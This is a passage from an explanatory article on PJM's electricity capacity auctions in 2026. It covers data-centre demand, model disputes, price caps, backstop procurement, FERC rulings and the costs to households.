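The last three auction prices were all at a temporary cap. In July 2026 PJM bought 6,831 megawatts less capacity than it required for 2028/29. The region as a whole had never fallen short before the auction for 2027/28. New plants and upgrades added only 525 megawatts, while forecast peak demand rose by 1,375. PJM (2026) said that the shortage means smaller reserves and more risk, but not necessarily blackouts.

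Monitoring Analytics, an independent company that watches PJM's markets for abuse, estimates the effect of data centres by recalculating each auction without them. Its president, Joseph Bowring, told the trade publication Utility Dive that data centres caused $6.3 billion, or 38%, of the July total. Over the last four auctions, they caused $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion, or 46%. As in the invented example, most of this money bought no extra capacity. Lahvis and colleagues report that data centres raised the 2026/27 total by 82.1% but the capacity bought by only 0.7%.

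Even without data centres, the July auction would have cost about $10 billion, several times as much as the auction for 2024/25. But 2024/25 is a poor baseline because, by the monitor's figures, its price was too low for typical gas, solar and wind plants to cover the yearly cost of staying open. Prices would probably have risen anyway.

### The argument over PJM's model

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its own model of the American grid, blames PJM's calculations for much of the cost. The firm says it spent six months reconstructing the reserve model. *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) concludes that PJM undercounts its existing plants by about 4 gigawatts. It argues that PJM ignores the extra power plants produce in cold air and the better winter preparation by owners since December 2022, when many gas plants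 failed in a storm called Elliott. It estimates that this error cost $6.7 billion for 2025/26 and $4.9 billion for 2026/27.

The market monitor also doubts that past storms are a good guide, since PJM now starts plants earlier when bad weather is coming. PJM replies that there is too little evidence to rule out many plants failing together again. Consultants hired by PJM suggested improvements but called the model "fit-for-purpose".

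The July auction partly supports SemiAnalysis. PJM counted 5,639 more megawatts of gas power than in the previous auction, mainly because it rated gas plants more highly, though some of the increase came from converted coal plants. The gain was smaller than it looks because PJM states its requirement in the same accredited megawatts, so higher ratings raise the requirement too. About 2,300 of the 3,600 megawatts added to the requirement came from the new ratings rather than higher demand.

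For 2025/26, the two explanations add up to more than the whole bill. Lahvis and colleagues' figures imply that data centres caused about $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion, and SemiAnalysis attributes $6.7 billion to errors in the model, for a total of $16 billion. Both can be right, because undercounting plants raises the bill much more when supply is tight. The bill would have been $5.4 billion without the data centres and $8.0 billion without the errors. If it would have been $2.2 billion with neither, as in the year before, the two together added $12.5 billion, while data centres alone would have added $5.8 billion and the errors alone $3.2 billion.

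amplification = 12.5 − 5.8 − 3.2 = $3.5 billion

This calculation depends on SemiAnalysis being right about the model, which other experts haven't settled.

### Too few new plants

High prices are supposed to attract new power plants, but in PJM developers first need permission to connect them to the grid. For years PJM studied requests one at a time, in the order they arrived. In the late 2010s it received far more requests than it could handle, many of them speculative. When one project dropped out, engineers often had to redo the studies for others. Lahvis and colleagues cite a finding that gas projects waited an average of 7.4 years between applying and getting a connection agreement. PJM now studies projects in groups and asks for growing deposits, which discourages speculation. In the first full round under the new process, 811 projects totalling about 220 gigawatts applied.

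PJM's slow queue for connecting new power plants had nothing to do with AI, and it did little visible harm while demand was flat. It may not explain most of the shortage, because capacity prices were below $60 per megawatt-day for the three years up to 2024/25, and few developers would have built gas plants at those prices even with permission to connect.

Developers who want to build gas plants now also face a turbine shortage. Customers worldwide ordered about 110 gigawatts of turbines in 2025, but factories could make only 60 to 70. Some estimates put the cost of a new gas plant at about $3,000 per kilowatt, up from $1,100 in 2022. The AI boom has contributed to this increase because data centres need the power. Local and state permits also delay many projects.

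The auctions come too late to help. Disputes over the rules delayed PJM's schedule, and the July auction took place only 23 months before the plants had to be ready. A new gas plant may take five years or more to build. The auction also guarantees the price for just one year, while a plant has to earn money for decades.

### The price cap

At the end of 2024, Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, complained to federal regulators about the price rise, and PJM agreed to limit prices to between about $175 and $325. The limit was a response to data centres, so unlike the slow queue, it is not an unrelated mistake.

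PJM calculated that without the limits, the July price would have been $554.72 in most of the region and $776.69 around Chicago, for a total of $29.7 billion. PJM would have paid the extra $13.3 billion for only 77 more megawatts, or over $170 million per megawatt for one year. A new gas plant costs about $3 million per megawatt to build. The market monitor had earlier estimated that the first two capped auctions saved $13.1 billion, Utility Dive reported.

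The calculation uses the offers that companies actually made, so it leaves out any that might have invested if they had expected higher prices. Brattle, a consultancy that advises PJM, estimated that a new gas plant needs the auction to pay it from less than $200 to more than $500, on top of its earnings from selling electricity. If investors expect high prices to be temporary, the range is $633 to $3,040, because they have to recover more of their money at once. A cap of $325 is below much of the first range and all of the second.

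PJM argues that scarcity prices can't last, because voters object and politicians step in, and that investors know this. *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* (Howland, 2026) quotes Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy warning of "an intervention doom loop".

So far the price cap has probably helped more than it has hurt, because few new plants could have come online in time at any price. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, calculated that only 7% of a projected $163 billion in capacity payments up to 2033 would go to new supply. The cap will do more harm once developers can buy turbines and connect plants to the grid quickly. Paying new plants more than old ones would encourage construction without raising payments to existing plants. SemiAnalysis says PJM runs the only capacity market in the world that doesn't distinguish between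 the two.

### Wind and solar after the 2025 budget law

The budget law of July 2025 ended the main federal tax credits for wind and solar years earlier than planned. Projects that had not begun construction by 4 July 2026 must be running by the end of 2027 to qualify. Credits for batteries continue into the 2030s, with limits on Chinese parts. The research firm Rhodium Group estimated that the law would more than halve the new clean power capacity built by 2035.

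For the country, that is a large loss of supply just as demand is growing. The effect on PJM's auctions is much smaller, because blackouts there are most likely on winter mornings and evenings, when solar panels produce little. PJM has credited solar with roughly a tenth of its full output, so if the law stopped 10 gigawatts of solar projects in PJM, the region would lose only about 1 gigawatt of accredited capacity, compared with a shortfall of 6.8 gigawatts. Wind and solar together supplied 3% of the capacity in July. The lost projects would still have made electricity cheaper on most days by replacing gas.

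Offshore wind matters more per megawatt because PJM has credited it with about two-thirds of its maximum output. Federal officials stopped approving new offshore projects in January 2025. The developer Ørsted had already cancelled two large New Jersey projects because of rising costs.

### The backstop auction

PJM's main response to the shortage is a one-off "backstop" purchase of new capacity at fixed prices for up to 15 years. It initially wanted to buy all 6.8 gigawatts missing from the July auction, with offers due from 30 September. PJM expects data-centre demand to grow by as much as 70 gigawatts by 2038, according to Howland's *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (2026).

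Builders have lacked a price fixed for 15 years, but somebody has to pay that price even if the data centres never open. Azhar (2026) reports in *Maryland Consumer Advocate Challenges PJM Plan to Buy Power* that, by the advocate's calculation, Maryland customers could face up to $562 million in long-term costs. States can assign the cost to new data centres, but none had passed a rule to do so when SemiAnalysis wrote in August.

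The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which must approve PJM's rules, accepted only part of the plan in September because of concerns about who would pay. PJM postponed the purchase (Howland, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*, 2026). By November, the revised plan meant PJM might buy as little as 630 megawatts, because utilities had lowered their forecasts for data centres and other large users (Howland, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*, 2026).

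That is a large revision in a few months, and it suggests that customers may be paying for data centres that will never be built. But the revision would not have changed the July price. According to a calculation from PJM's demand curve, the price would have fallen below the cap only if the requirement had been more than 8,000 megawatts lower.

Forecasts can also be too low. In summer 2025, new large users around Chicago used 14% more power than forecast, and those in Dominion's area, which is mostly in Virginia, used 12% more. In two other areas they used 12% and 2% less than forecast, and in three others the forecast increases did not appear.

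### Cutting off data centres first

PJM also proposed letting data centres connect before there were enough power plants, on condition that they would be the first to lose power in a shortage. Those that brought their own new supply would be exempt. The proposal would have protected households and let AI companies start sooner. Many data centres already have backup generators they could use in a shortage.

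In October, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan for connecting large users, finding that it intruded on the states' powers and appeared to be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). Divided authority is an obstacle because FERC regulates wholesale markets while states regulate sales to final customers, and PJM covers all or part of 13 states. In November, PJM proposed studying new power plants and new large users together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

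Bowring wants data centres to sign contracts with new power plants, and PJM to hold a separate auction for those that can't. If data centres competed with one another for scarce capacity, households would no longer pay the higher price. In March 2026 Google, Meta, Microsoft and others promised at the White House to protect consumers from price rises. Bowring says the companies can't keep that promise under PJM's current rules.

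### The December auction

On 18 November consumer advocates asked PJM to delay its next auction, which covers June 2029 to May 2030. The market monitor also wanted to wait until PJM had taken data centres out of the forecast, as Howland (2026) reports in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*. PJM's board refused, and its chair, Paula Conboy, wrote that a late postponement "would be disruptive to the markets as a whole" and that removing data centres could leave the region with too little power.

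Official advocates from Maryland, Delaware, Illinois, Pennsylvania and Ohio then appealed to FERC on 27 November. They warned that it might be impossible to rerun the auction or refund customers afterwards, according to Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026). PJM answered that an emergency request less than two weeks before the auction was the wrong way to make such a large change.

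Liu (2026) reports in *PJM capacity auction opens December 9* that FERC had not ruled by 7 December. Bidding was due to run from 9 to 15 December, with a price between $181.91 and $337.83.

Both sides have a reasonable point. The cap limits what customers can lose from an auction based on a bad forecast, but that loss could still be large, since the last three auctions each cost about $16 billion. A delayed auction would have left two and a half years before the power was needed, more time than the July auction left.

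### Texas and the national outlook

Texas has no capacity auction, so power plants earn money mainly by selling electricity, whose price can reach $5,000 per megawatt-hour in a shortage. The state connects new plants quickly but may require them to reduce output when power lines are full. It has built solar panels and batteries very fast. Most of Texas is outside FERC's control of wholesale markets, so one state government can set rules for the whole system. A 2025 law requires new users of 75 megawatts or more to have equipment that lets the grid operator cut them off in an emergency, which is close to what PJM tried to do.

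A weakness of the Texan rules is that nobody has to promise that a plant will be available. In February 2021 extreme cold stopped gas wells and power plants, about 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, and the state counted 246 deaths. Capacity payments might not have prevented this, since plants that PJM had paid to be available also failed during Winter Storm Elliott. But PJM had more reserves and avoided blackouts.

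In January 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the United States and Canada, forecast in its ten-year assessment that summer peak demand would grow by 224 gigawatts over the decade, mostly because of data centres. That is over two-thirds more growth than it had forecast a year earlier. It expected 13 of 23 areas to have trouble meeting demand, with PJM and Texas among those at highest risk. So faster connection has not been enough to protect Texas. The demand forecast may be too high, because it relies on utilities' own estimates and developers often ask several utilities to supply the same project.

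### Households, blackouts and delay

Households are already paying for higher capacity prices. A family whose share of the capacity requirement is 3 kilowatts would pay less than $3 a month for it at $28.92 per megawatt per day, and about $29 at $325. Some families pay less because their utility owns plants or has long contracts. New Jersey's utilities buy nearly all their capacity at auction, and average electricity bills there rose by 17% to 20% in 2025. Higher bills hurt poorer families most, because they spend a larger share of their income on electricity.

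A blackout would harm everyone, including people who use little power. If PJM were 5,000 megawatts short at the peak, utilities would have to cut about 3% of demand, probably by switching off districts in turn for an hour or two. That would be bearable on a summer evening, but much more dangerous in severe cold if plants kept failing for days. A capacity shortage has not yet forced PJM to do this, but bills have already risen.

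AI companies lose more from delay than from high capacity prices. SemiAnalysis says many developers have given up on PJM and are building elsewhere or generating their own power. Suppose a one-gigawatt data centre costs $10 billion without its chips, and lenders provide $9 billion at 6%. Each year of waiting for power costs $540 million in interest, while a year of capacity costs about $120 million at $325 per megawatt-day, or about $200 million at the uncapped July price. Most developers would gain by paying far more for capacity if that brought power sooner, but paying more in PJM's auction doesn't move a data centre up the queue.
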